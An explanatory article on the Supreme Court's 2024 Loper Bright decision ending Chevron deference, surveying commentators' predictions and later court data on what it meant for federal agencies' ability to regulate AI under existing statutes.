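# The end of Chevron deference and what it meant for AI regulation, July 2024

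## What did the Supreme Court decide in Loper Bright?

Chevron deference required US federal courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that the agency administered. The rule was named after a 1984 case about air pollution. The Supreme Court ended it on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over who should pay for observers on herring boats. The ruling applies to every field in which agencies regulate under statutes. People working on AI policy took notice because Congress had passed no general law on AI, so a federal regulator who wanted to act would mostly have to rely on older statutes.

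### Chevron's two steps

Congress regulates largely by passing statutes that set goals and some requirements, then delegating the work of carrying them out to agencies. An agency fills in the details mainly through rulemaking, the formal process for issuing binding general rules. It can also bring an enforcement action, a case against one company under existing law. A company that objects to a rule can sue, and a court then decides whether the agency stayed within the powers Congress gave it. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, unless Congress displaces its provisions with another statute (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

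*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* concerned an unclear term in the Clean Air Act, which required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. If each boiler or smokestack was a source, a factory might need a permit to change one of them. If the whole plant was the source, the factory could avoid the permit by offsetting higher emissions from one piece of equipment with cuts at another. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the whole-plant reading. The Supreme Court upheld it and set out a two-step test for judging an agency's reading of a statute. Within a few years, the Court and the federal appeals courts were using that test routinely.

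At step one, a judge used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, that settled the question, whatever the agency's view. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge went on to step two and asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible. A judge who would have read the statute differently still had to accept a reasonable agency reading.

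Agencies could also change how they read a statute. *Brand X*, a 2005 decision about broadband, even let an agency's new reading replace one that a court had already adopted, unless the court had found the statute unambiguous. At the January 2024 oral argument in *Relentless, Inc. v. Department of Commerce*, the companion case to *Loper Bright*, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that successive administrations had repeatedly reversed the broadband rules since then.

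By then the doctrine had shrunk somewhat. It mostly covered readings that an agency had adopted through public rulemaking or a formal hearing. The Supreme Court had not relied on it to uphold an agency since 2016, but lower courts still used it. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the dissent in Loper Bright, cited a count of more than 18,000 federal decisions that mention Chevron.

### The herring boats and the holding

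The Magnuson-Stevens Act, a 1976 fisheries law, lets the government require fishing boats to carry observers who collect data on the catch. The Act makes three groups pay for their observers: foreign vessels, vessels in certain quota programs, and vessels in the North Pacific. For the two domestic groups, it caps the fee at two or three percent of the value of the fish. It has no clause making Atlantic herring boats pay. The National Marine Fisheries Service once paid for the herring observers itself. In 2020 it issued a rule that aimed to put observers on half of certain boats' trips and made the owners hire and pay an observer when the government didn't assign one. The agency estimated that this would cost owners up to $710 a day and cut their annual returns by up to 20 percent.

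Two groups of herring companies sued, and both lost in the lower courts. The federal appeals court in Washington found the Act somewhat unclear and deferred to the agency at step two. The appeals court in Boston also upheld the rule under the Chevron framework, but declined to say which step its decision rested on. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to overrule or clarify Chevron, so it never decided whether herring boats had to pay. It vacated both judgments and sent the cases back for the lower courts to reconsider the Act without deference.

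The vote was 6–2 in Loper Bright and 6–3 in Relentless. The counts differ because Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson took no part in Loper Bright but joined the dissent in Relentless.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, based the decision on section 706 of the APA, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law." The same section sets deferential standards for reviewing policy choices and facts. Judges may set aside a policy choice if it is arbitrary or capricious, and a factual finding from a formal proceeding if substantial evidence does not support it. Section 706 sets no deferential standard for questions of law, and Roberts thought Congress would have written one had it wanted one. He added that every statute has a best reading, however hard it is to find, and wrote of an agency's interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible."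 He reasoned that judges routinely find the best reading in cases that involve no agency, without giving up and declaring that the law has no answer.

Kagan replied that section 706 prescribes no standard of review for legal questions, whether deferential or fresh. She argued that a judge who asks whether the agency's reading is reasonable still decides a question of law. She also cited two well-known cases from just before the APA, in which the Court had deferred to agencies on who counted as a "producer" of coal and whether newsboys were "employees." Roberts answered that those cases turned on particular facts, and that the Court had been far from consistent even in cases of that kind. He conceded that the section does not expressly require fresh review, but he thought the long tradition of independent judging made such wording unnecessary. The majority's argument therefore relies on legal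 history at least as much as on the text, and the two sides disagree most about that history.

Because the majority based its decision on the APA, Congress could restore Chevron deference by amending that law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the deference also violates the Constitution, which would mean Congress could not restore it. Roman Martinez, the lawyer for the Relentless companies, had made the same argument before the Supreme Court, but the majority did not adopt it.

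### What agencies kept

Courts can still give weight to an agency's reading of its own statute. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 case that Roberts cited with approval, the weight depends on how persuasive the reading is. Courts consider how thorough the agency was, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent, so an agency that reverses itself with each new president can expect less weight. A reading may be especially useful to a judge if it dates from about the time Congress passed the statute and hasn't changed since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

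Courts also still review agencies' factual findings and policy choices deferentially. If an agency finds that a chemical causes cancer or that software fails in a certain way, a judge will not redo the science, but will decide what the word "hazard" means in the statute without deferring to the agency.

Roberts wrote that past decisions upholding particular agency actions under Chevron, including the 1984 decision itself, remain precedents, and that a court's reliance on Chevron is not by itself a reason to overturn them. Kagan replied that a court that wanted to discard such a precedent could always find some further justification, and that this assurance did not protect agency interpretations that nobody had yet challenged in court.

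Congress can still give an agency discretion, provided a court finds that the statute does so. For anyone drafting a new law, this is the most important thing the decision left in place. The Supreme Court's majority described three ways Congress can do it.

Congress can let an agency define a term in a statute, which lawyers call an express delegation. A footnote in the opinion gives two examples. The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts certain workers who provide "companionship services" to the old or infirm, and it lets the Secretary of Labor define those words by regulation. Another law requires people to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard," a phrase that the Commission defines.

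Congress can also empower an agency to "fill up the details" of a statutory scheme. Roberts took this phrase from an 1825 case, *Wayman v. Southard*, and gave no modern example. Kagan's dissent pointed to the footnote on definitions for this category as well. The nuclear provision shows how close the two categories are, since Congress created a duty to report and the Commission decides which defects trigger it.

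Congress can also give an agency discretion by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable." The Court's footnoted example is a provision directing EPA to regulate power plants if its Administrator finds regulation "appropriate and necessary." That discretion has limits, and in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the Court held that EPA could not ignore cost when deciding what was "appropriate."

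In all three situations, the judge first decides how far the grant of power extends, without deferring to the agency. The agency can choose within that limit, and the judge checks only that it reasoned sensibly. Martinez had given a simple example at oral argument. If a statute lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency chooses among them, but the court decides whether pink counts as red.

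### One rule under both tests

A dispute about electric motors shows what changed. *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024), which the Institute for Law & AI published a month before the ruling, used the dispute to explain Chevron deference. The Department of Energy had the power to set energy conservation standards for "small electric motors," and in 2010 it issued standards for motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' trade association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not "small" under the statute. Congress had defined the term, and the association claimed that this definition was unambiguous, according to the text of the opinion on FindLaw.

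In *National Electrical Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the Fourth Circuit had to decide under Chevron whether the statute was unclear about motors of 1 to 3 horsepower and, if so, whether the department's reading was reasonable. The court answered yes to both and upheld the standards. It was not an easy case, and one of the three judges dissented.

A court reviewing the same rule for the first time today would ask only whether the best reading of the statute covers motors of 1 to 3 horsepower. The department could explain how engineers and the motor trade use the term, and a judge might find that convincing. But if the judge still thought the manufacturers had a slightly better argument, the manufacturers would win. Under Chevron, the same judge could have found both readings reasonable and would then have had to rule for the department. Bullock expected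 suits of this kind to succeed more often without Chevron, which seems right for close cases, but Chevron's end makes no difference where the text plainly favors one side.

The answer would change again if Congress had told the department to define "small electric motor" using its own judgment about which motors needed standards. The court would then ask whether the department's definition fell within that grant, and the department would probably win. Bullock's equivalent example for AI was a law that gave the Department of Commerce discretion to define "frontier model," a term for the most advanced AI systems.

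### Justice Kagan's dissent and the question about AI

Kagan defended Chevron as a good guess about what Congress wants. Legislators know that their statutes will contain gaps, and in her view they would usually rather have an agency fill them than a court. One reason is that agencies have expertise. The Food and Drug Administration regulates proteins as biological products, which raises the question of whether an alpha amino acid polymer is a protein. The agency has scientists on staff, while Kagan knew few judges who would feel confident answering. Agencies also have experience with how a whole program runs. One that has sorted many animal populations into "distinct" ones is better placed to say whether Washington State's gray squirrels are distinct. Kagan also argued that agencies are more accountable, because they answer to a president, who answers to voters, while federal judges answer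 to neither. She applied this to trade-offs between competing interests, such as how many sightseeing flights to allow over the Grand Canyon after Congress ordered the "substantial restoration of the natural quiet" there.

At oral argument in January, Justice Elena Kagan asked Roman Martinez, who was arguing against Chevron, to suppose that Congress passed an AI bill giving a new or existing agency various powers. However carefully Congress drafted the bill, she said, it would leave gaps without saying who should fill them, because on this subject it "can hardly see a week in the future." She asked whether Congress would want courts or people who knew about AI to settle those questions. Martinez answered that Congress should set the rules for AI and could delegate some policymaking to agencies, but that interpreting the law once it was written belonged to the courts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh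 then suggested that Congress could authorize "reasonable" or "appropriate" limits, which would give the agency room to respond to conditions five or ten years later.

Kagan returned to the subject near the end of her dissent. She listed matters over which she expected judges to play "a commanding role," and after climate change, health care, finance and transportation, she asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?"

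Roberts, without addressing AI specifically, replied that Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions and that courts did so in agency cases before 1984. Judges can draw on the parties' knowledge of the subject, briefs from outside groups, and the agency's own experience. He also objected that Chevron applied to all kinds of ambiguities, including those that had little to do with an agency's technical knowledge.

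This is a fair answer to the worry about proteins, since a judge can learn what a polymer is, but a weaker one on the Grand Canyon, where the experts could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much noise to allow. Roberts argued that resolving an ambiguity is legal interpretation, and that agencies make policy only where Congress has delegated it to them. A phrase as loose as "substantial restoration" might well count as such a delegation, and the agency would then go on choosing much as before. The ruling's effect therefore depends a good deal on how readily judges treat general words as grants of discretion, and the opinion gives them only a few examples.

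### Other limits on agencies

Besides Loper Bright, the major questions doctrine already constrained federal regulators. The doctrine, which the Court had applied to EPA's climate rules in 2022, requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance, even if its reading of the statute is otherwise plausible.

On 26 June 2024, the Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* that two states and several social media users lacked standing to seek an order stopping federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts. It did not decide when such informal pressure becomes unconstitutional.

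On June 27, 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties against a person for fraud, that person has a right to a jury trial. The Commission must therefore bring such cases in federal court, not before its in-house judges.

On 1 July, the Court held in *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) that the default six-year period for challenging a federal rule under the APA starts when the rule injures the person suing, not when the agency issues it, according to SCOTUSblog's summary. A new company can thus challenge a decades-old rule. The Regulatory Review's *Corner Post Broadens Loper Bright, But Footnote 8 Offers a Limit* pointed out that the two rulings together leave regulations of any age far more exposed to the claim that the agency never had the power to issue them.

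## What did AI policy writers expect in the week after the ruling?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long weekly roundup of AI news, in which he quotes other people's posts and argues with them. His *AI #71: Farewell to Chevron* (2024), published a week after Loper Bright, collected much of what people who follow AI policy had said about the ruling.

Mowshowitz made six predictions, scattered among his replies to other people.

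1. Regulators will find it much harder to "muddle through" with existing laws while they learn more about AI.
2. When Congress does pass a law on AI, it will have to settle more questions in the text and grant authority more explicitly, or companies will challenge the regulator in court.
3. The argument against state regulation becomes weaker. Mowshowitz didn't explain this, but presumably it is now harder to tell a state legislator that federal agencies can manage with the laws they have.
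4. Congress will not step up and do its job.
5. If courts make formal rules impractical but leave room for "insinuation and threats," agencies will use those.
6. Not much will change overall. Mowshowitz expected a mess, but thought that the talk of disasters and opportunities would prove overblown because workarounds would mostly suffice.

He also raised a possibility he hadn't seen anyone discuss. If courts now resolve every ambiguity against the agency, Congress might give agencies more power than it would otherwise have wanted to, and regulators would then use it. The premise is too strong, since a judge looking for the best reading will sometimes agree with the agency. Still, a legislator who fears losing in court might well grant too much power.

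### Can old laws become much harder to use while little changes?

Mowshowitz's expectations seem inconsistent at first. He expected little change because Congress can still delegate authority explicitly, but he also expected Congress to do nothing, which rules out the only workaround he described. AI has hardly any federal law of its own, so a good deal changes if regulators find existing law much harder to use.

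He may have meant that officials would keep about as much influence over AI companies as before, but exercise it through hints and one-off cases. Elsewhere in the roundup he argued that periods without any law never last long, and that people who block explicit rules end up with implicit ones. On this view, blocking explicit rules makes regulation worse without much reducing it.

He may instead have been guessing about the government as a whole. That fits the text better, since he had said he would cover Chevron generally. Most agency work never depended on deference. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* pointed out that the doctrine mattered only in the fairly narrow class of cases where a court disagreed with an agency's reading but still found it reasonable. An agency that applies a decades-old statute to chatbots is more likely than most to face such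 a case, so the ruling could change little in general but matter more for AI. The claim about AI would still be wrong if agencies rarely needed deference for what they wanted to do about AI.

### Soft law or enforcement

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave the fullest account of how agencies would get around the ruling. He published one post on the day of the ruling and another on 2 July.

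Thierer argued that without deference, a formal rule is more likely to fail in court, while informal pressure had become harder to challenge because the Court in Murthy had turned away people who complained of it. He therefore expected agencies that want to influence AI developers to prefer soft law: guidance, recommended best practices, workshops, working groups, notices about when they will hold off enforcing, and "jawboning," or informal pressure from officials. He expected "should consider" and "might want to" to replace "shall" and "must" in AI policy, and thought some of that policy would appear only in speeches and meetings. Courts might eventually limit these practices, he thought, but only years later, when few people still cared.

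Thierer has written that soft law sometimes works well when agencies act in good faith and Congress stays silent, but that agencies can easily abuse it if it has no limits.

Thierer's argument is weakest on Murthy. He wrote that the Court was "greenlighting" jawboning, but it held only that these plaintiffs lacked standing. The Dispatch's *The Supreme Court Term in Review* (2024) quoted Robert Corn-Revere of the free-speech group FIRE, who noted that the majority still recognized courts' power to stop such pressure when someone proves it. An AI developer under direct pressure from an agency would have a better claim to standing than the social media users in Murthy had. In *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thought that only the company would be able to sue and was unsure on what grounds it could. It might also prefer to keep quiet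 because it has to keep dealing with the same officials. Ball considered this kind of governance by email "undoubtedly worse than Chevron."

Thierer titled the second post *Why the End of Chevron Deference is Largely Meaningless for AI Policy*. In a passage that The Dispatch reproduced, he expected the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no formal regulatory powers, to produce informal guidelines without any cost-benefit analysis or APA process. He also expected government officials to press developers into "voluntary commitments" to follow them. If AI policy was already made this way, the ruling would have little effect on it.

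That makes Thierer's prediction hard to test. Agencies were using soft law on AI before June 2024, so later examples, such as the "off the books" regulation of AI companies described in Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026), don't show that Loper Bright had any effect. A case in which an agency planned a binding rule but issued guidance instead because of the ruling would be much better evidence.

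Justin Slaughter suspected that many agencies would now try to regulate new subjects such as AI through enforcement actions instead of rules. The crypto podcast Bankless introduced him as policy director at Paradigm, an investment firm, and a former adviser at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted, Slaughter recalled asking a friend, a senior official who disliked crypto, why the SEC brought cases against crypto firms when it could write rules for them. The friend replied that the current Supreme Court could strike down regulations much more easily than enforcement actions. Slaughter doubted that relying on enforcement would work for long, because he thought the Court was hostile to any power that Congress had not explicitly delegated.

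The official's reasoning is plausible. A rule covers a whole industry and gives many companies a reason to sue, while an enforcement action concerns what one company did. The SEC also seldom used Chevron to justify enforcement actions, according to the DeFi Education Fund, a crypto advocacy group, so losing it would matter little there. In most crypto cases, the SEC relied on a test for investment contracts that the Supreme Court itself had set in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* But enforcement was also getting harder, because *Jarkesy* had just forced the SEC to take its fraud-penalty cases to federal court.

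Matt Bruenig, a labor lawyer, argued that agencies had good reason to avoid rulemaking even under Chevron. His example was the National Labor Relations Board, which can change its policy by writing a rule or by deciding a dispute in a new way. The board spent several years on a formal rule defining when a company counts as a joint employer of another company's workers, and a federal district judge in Texas immediately struck it down. Bruenig thought it worked far better for the board to signal where the law might go and then decide individual cases. He added that the obstacles people put in the way of rules also create the legal uncertainty businesses complain about.

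Chevron evidently did little to protect that rule. Bruenig's example supports Mowshowitz's guess that little would change. It also weakens the idea that Loper Bright would start agencies moving away from rulemaking, since some had already done so.

### Celebration and alarm

Many people in technology were delighted. On the day of the ruling, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan wrote in *Chevron Dominance* that "countless new startups just became feasible." He gave three examples of agencies he believed had acted without explicit authority from Congress: the Food and Drug Administration forced 23andMe to take its genetic tests offline, nuclear regulators required radiation exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable," and the Securities and Exchange Commission claimed power over cryptocurrency. Austen Allred, a startup founder, thought the ruling might be the most important thing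 to happen to startups in a long time.

Srinivasan's examples don't support such a broad claim. He argued that Congress could not have given the SEC authority over crypto in 1933 and 1934 because crypto did not exist. But a law about securities can cover a new kind of security without naming it. Mowshowitz made much the same reply, and thought the SEC had a sound legal basis. Srinivasan also wrote that the ruling cast doubt on all of regulators' existing "made-up rules", although Roberts had said that past decisions upholding agency actions would stand.

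An anonymous entrepreneur whom Mowshowitz quoted gave a more practical reason to celebrate. This person wrote that court precedents are usually more predictable than whatever a regulator may decide three years after a startup has spent its investors' money, and that small companies can almost never get a regulator to tell them anything in advance. By contrast, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), warned companies to prepare for years of instability while judges in different circuits ruled on subjects they had never considered. His warning appeared in *Around the halls* (2024), by Malamud, Kerry and others at Brookings. Mowshowitz thought that new lawsuits would bring some clarity, but that agencies would write fewer rules and give vaguer hints, which startups don't want. Wheeler is probably right about the first few years, because precedents help a company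 only after somebody else has paid to litigate them.

On the other side, Deb Raji, who researches how to audit AI systems, feared that the ruling had gutted the government's ability to respond to AI. As Mowshowitz summarized her view, the country had depended entirely on agencies' authority to make rules and their flexibility to adapt as circumstances changed. The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence After the Chevron Ruling* also predicted that AI policy in particular would suffer. Axios reported that Congress would now have to "write laws that predict the future," because legislators could no longer set basic rules and let agencies apply them to new circumstances.

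Axios's description misstates the law, since Congress can still give an agency discretion over circumstances that nobody has foreseen. Mark MacCarthy, another Brookings contributor, even said that for clear grants of authority "Chevron lives on." The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, likewise stressed in *Supreme Court's Chevron Ruling Underscores the Need for Clear Congressional Action* (2024), a statement released on the day of the ruling, that Congress could still empower an AI regulator if it spoke clearly. Raji's worry is harder to dismiss because it concerns the period before Congress acts, which might never end.

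In *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts* (2024), researchers Murdick and Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still advised agencies to use their existing authority rather than pursue new regulations. They acknowledged that the ruling would raise questions about how agencies understood that authority. They also saw the ruling as an opening for a more flexible approach, with more reporting of AI incidents and more use of private expertise.

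### Would Congress write clearer laws?

Shoshana Weissmann, a policy analyst at R Street, welcomed the ruling and blamed legislators for making Chevron matter so much. She argued that ambiguous statutes let agency policy swing widely from one president to the next. She said Congress writes them anyway because members are short of time and staff, some are lazy, and some want an agency to take the blame for an unpopular decision. Others believe the agency knows better, but Weissmann thought these members should ask the agency's experts to help draft the bill, so that the result is binding. She noted that many of the politicians who had wanted Chevron gone had also failed to write clear laws.

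This argument is persuasive where legislators knew the question and avoided it. It doesn't help much with AI, because the Congresses that wrote the older statutes could not have foreseen generative AI, and a judge could not have learned from clearer prose what they wanted done about it. Weissmann did accept that Congress can still assign tasks to agencies, which is the more realistic remedy for a technology that keeps changing.

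Kosar, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, predicted that groups that lost in court would eventually press Congress harder to act. Mowshowitz answered such hopes by pointing out that Congress fails to fix even tax provisions that everyone agrees are mistakes, because the side that wants the fix less holds out for a deal. Wheeler noted that legislators often need ambiguity to get enough votes for a bill, so a demand for precision makes passing one harder. Pressure on Congress may well grow as Kosar expected, but these obstacles would remain.

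### Was the ruling a good one?

Ball thought the majority had the law right. He expected the effects to take years to appear, and thought they might be smaller than some people forecast because Chevron had already been losing importance. Ball prefers to govern AI through existing laws about conduct, and thought it reasonable that the Department of Transportation regulates self-driving cars and the FDA regulates AI in medical devices. He wrote that agencies could still regulate AI in ways like these, but less easily, and that different judges would read the same law differently.

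Ball was less comfortable with the judges. Roberts had expressed great confidence in courts' ability to resolve technical ambiguities, yet the Supreme Court had repeatedly avoided deciding hard questions about the internet. Ball recalled Kagan's remark, during an earlier social media case, that the justices are not the "9 greatest experts on the internet." The comparison is imperfect because neither *Murthy* nor the two *NetChoice* cases required the justices to interpret a statute that a federal agency administers. The Court decided *Murthy* on standing, and the *NetChoice* cases, decided on 1 July, concerned First Amendment challenges to state social media laws.

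Mowshowitz also approved of the ruling, but gave his reasons only briefly. He cited William Eden's observation that judges are experts at working out who has jurisdiction over what, and the argument by Brendan Carr, then a member of the FCC, that Chevron was an oddity and that courts don't defer in this way elsewhere in the law. Mowshowitz added that agencies had often overreached, so courts had to police the limits of their power anyway, and that those limits should now become clearer.

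A reader who commented on the roundup disagreed, and thought the justices had taken power for themselves by discarding forty years of precedent. Nobody, the reader argued, can always write laws that are complete, unambiguous and good policy. The reader did not fully trust agencies, but trusted them more than a judge the plaintiffs had picked. On drug safety, for example, the reader expected the FDA to make better-informed decisions than a federal judge in northern Texas.

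This is only partly right about expertise, since judges still defer to an agency's scientific findings. The Dispatch defended the ruling on similar grounds, arguing that agencies are experts on technical matters and courts on statutes. But technical and legal questions are often hard to separate. Cameron Kerry, who helped lead the Commerce Department when it was working on the herring observer program, wrote in the Brookings collection that the questions a statute leaves open are more often about policy and technical choices than about interpretation. Even so, he had thought that the observer program pushed the bounds of the department's authority.

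The reader's complaint about picking judges is stronger, and Mowshowitz's reasons for giving legal questions to courts in general don't address it. Under Chevron, judges who read a statute differently could all uphold the agency's reading as reasonable. They can no longer do that, so an agency's chances depend more on which judge hears the case.

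## Could federal agencies still regulate AI under existing law?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest existing power over AI companies, because its main statute, the FTC Act, covers most businesses that deal with consumers. The Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce," a phrase Bullock used to show why losing Chevron deference would matter for AI. The FTC needs no new law to act against deceptive advertising that uses AI. But the words "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" date from 1938, and lawyers still argue about what they cover. An agency that applies a statute this old to a technology its drafters couldn't have imagined will face questions the text doesn't answer.

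If the FTC issued a rule declaring it "unfair" to release a chatbot without first testing how it responds to suicidal users, a court would now have to decide for itself what "unfair" covers. Under Chevron, the court could have found the word ambiguous and accepted the rule.

The FTC's position is somewhat better than the 1938 wording suggests, because Congress later amended the statute. A 1975 amendment lets the agency issue rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive, which looks much like the express delegation that Roberts approved. In 1994 Congress limited "unfair" practices to those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, when consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The chatbot rule might well survive if the FTC had good evidence of injury, since courts still defer to agencies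 on facts. A rule meant to stop AI from helping someone build a weapon would fit the statute less well, because most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

The FTC kept making rules after Loper Bright. In August 2024, seven weeks after the decision, it issued a rule against fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly gave instructions to federal agencies. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for testing AI, asked departments for reports, and led to rules on how the government uses AI. None of this depended on Chevron, because a guideline or report places no legal duty on a company, so a court has no agency reading of a statute to accept or reject. The order also encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing powers over AI, including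 rulemaking. If challenged, any resulting rule would have had to match the court's own best reading of the statute.

The order's reporting duty was different because it bound private companies. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the run and its safety practices. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government secure what it needs for national defense. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the Act "unambiguously" allows such a requirement. The Act lets the president demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer it, and "appropriate" is one of the flexible words that grant discretion under Loper Bright. A company could still have argued that a commercial chatbot's safety tests have too little to do with defense production, and a judge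 would have decided that point without deferring to the department.

Ball supported basic reporting by the most advanced developers. But he worried that regulation would happen in emails between companies and Commerce employees, outside any formal legal process. An official who had read a company's answers might tell the company that the department disliked one of its safety practices, or that it should hold back a model until after the election.

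In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to turn the duty into a formal rule. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters* would have required quarterly reports from companies that were training models above the threshold or had very large computing clusters. The bureau would then have asked them questions, such as how they protected their models from theft and what their safety tests had found. The proposal partly addressed Ball's concern, since the public could read and comment on what companies would have to disclose, but it would not have stopped officials from making suggestions afterward. It also counts against the prediction that agencies would retreat from rules to soft law, because the bureau proposed a binding AI rule less than three months after the end of Chevron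 deference.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the bureau had issued a final rule. No court had ruled on the reporting duty, which ended because of an election and not because of Loper Bright.

### How agencies have fared in court

The most detailed figures come from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors strong regulation. Its report *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling. It counted a win for the agency whenever the court agreed with the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason. Agencies won 52 of the 91 cases, or 57 percent. A 2017 study by law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won 77.4 percent of cases under Chevron and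 56 percent under Skidmore.

The agencies' chances varied a great deal with the way the court resolved the case.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed a precedent from the Chevron era | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| It found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| It found that the statute gives the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| It chose the best reading, considering Skidmore factors | 15 | 8 | 53% |
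| It chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Skidmore weight made no visible difference in the 15 cases. That's discouraging for anyone who hoped agencies' expertise in AI would persuade judges, although the sample is too small to settle the matter. Some judges used the Skidmore factors against an agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice.

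Goodwin and Holm suggest that agencies should try to persuade courts that a statute is ambiguous, since agencies fare badly when a court finds it clear. This may confuse cause and effect, because a judge who thinks an agency is wrong will often write that the statute is clearly against it. The same could be true of the 89 percent, though that pattern is at least what one would expect from the Supreme Court's opinion.

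The drop from 77 to 57 percent is also hard to interpret. Barnett and Walker studied appeals courts, while the newer sample includes trial courts, and companies may now sue over rules they would once have left alone. Ryan Mulvey, a lawyer at a free-market advocacy group, accepted the figures but argued in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) that the lower rate may only show how far Chevron had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers. He added that Loper Bright doesn't require judges to start by asking whether a statute is ambiguous. The win rate can't show whether he is right, because it doesn't measure how many of the agencies' readings were correct.

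New rules have done much worse than that average. Craig (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, found that lower federal courts had invalidated new rules almost 84 percent of the time but treated other agency actions, especially orders, quite differently. Craig thought many of the rules would have been vulnerable even without Loper Bright. The two studies' results differ partly because the 91 cases cover much more than new regulations; one, for example, was about the phrase "crime of child abuse" in immigration law. Craig's result is more relevant to AI, because a general rule for AI developers would be new and companies would very likely challenge it. It also gives some support to the SEC official who told Justin Slaughter that courts could strike down rules more easily than enforcement actions.

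Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reported a Justice Department attorney's statement that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. NOTUS's *Why Donald Trump's Judicial Picks Will Be the Most Powerful Judges* cited a count by the left-leaning group Democracy Forward, which found more than 150 lower-court cases citing *Loper Bright* in the first six months after the ruling. In a handful of them, judges explicitly relied on it to strike down Biden-era rules.

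The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judicial Activism and Loper Bright* (October 2026) examined 83 of the same 91 cases for signs that judges use their new freedom to reach results they like. It left out five cases that precedent had settled, two that magistrate judges had decided, and one that followed an earlier Skidmore ruling. It then compared the party of the president who had appointed the judge with the party of the administration whose reading was in dispute. Republican appointees called the statute unambiguous, which usually means the agency loses, in 12 of 39 cases with Democratic readings (31 percent) and 3 of 14 with Republican readings (21 percent). Democratic appointees did so in 2 of 18 cases with Democratic readings and 2 of 12 with Republican ones.

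These differences are far too small to show bias. One more such case among the 14 would have raised the 21 percent figure to 29 percent and almost closed the gap. The study conceded that its data do not allow firm conclusions, but still called the emerging picture troubling. Mulvey replied in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Center for Progressive Reform Once Again Distorts Loper Bright and Judicial Review* (2026) that nearly 3,000 federal district court decisions now cite Loper Bright. Many mention it only in passing, but a sample of 83 is still small. He also objected that the study set no baseline for how many Democratic and Republican rules were open to challenge.

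Courts are also striking down older rules. In October 2026 the Eighth Circuit applied Loper Bright to invalidate the Federal Reserve's 21-cent cap on card swipe fees, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Corner Post brought the case, and its earlier Supreme Court victory had allowed newer companies to challenge old regulations.

Neither these studies nor the commentary on federal AI policy mentions a decision applying Loper Bright to an agency's attempt to regulate AI developers, though an obscure one might exist among the thousands that cite the ruling. The nearest well-known case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image whose application listed an AI system as the only author. The judges interpreted the Copyright Act themselves and agreed with the Office. But the case was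 about who can hold a copyright, so it offers little guidance on what duties an agency may place on an AI company.

### Loosening rules in the name of the best reading

The Trump administration has used Loper Bright to justify deregulation. In an April 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, the president told agencies to look for rules that conflict with any of ten Supreme Court decisions, with Loper Bright listed first. He directed them to repeal such rules without public comment where the law allowed it.

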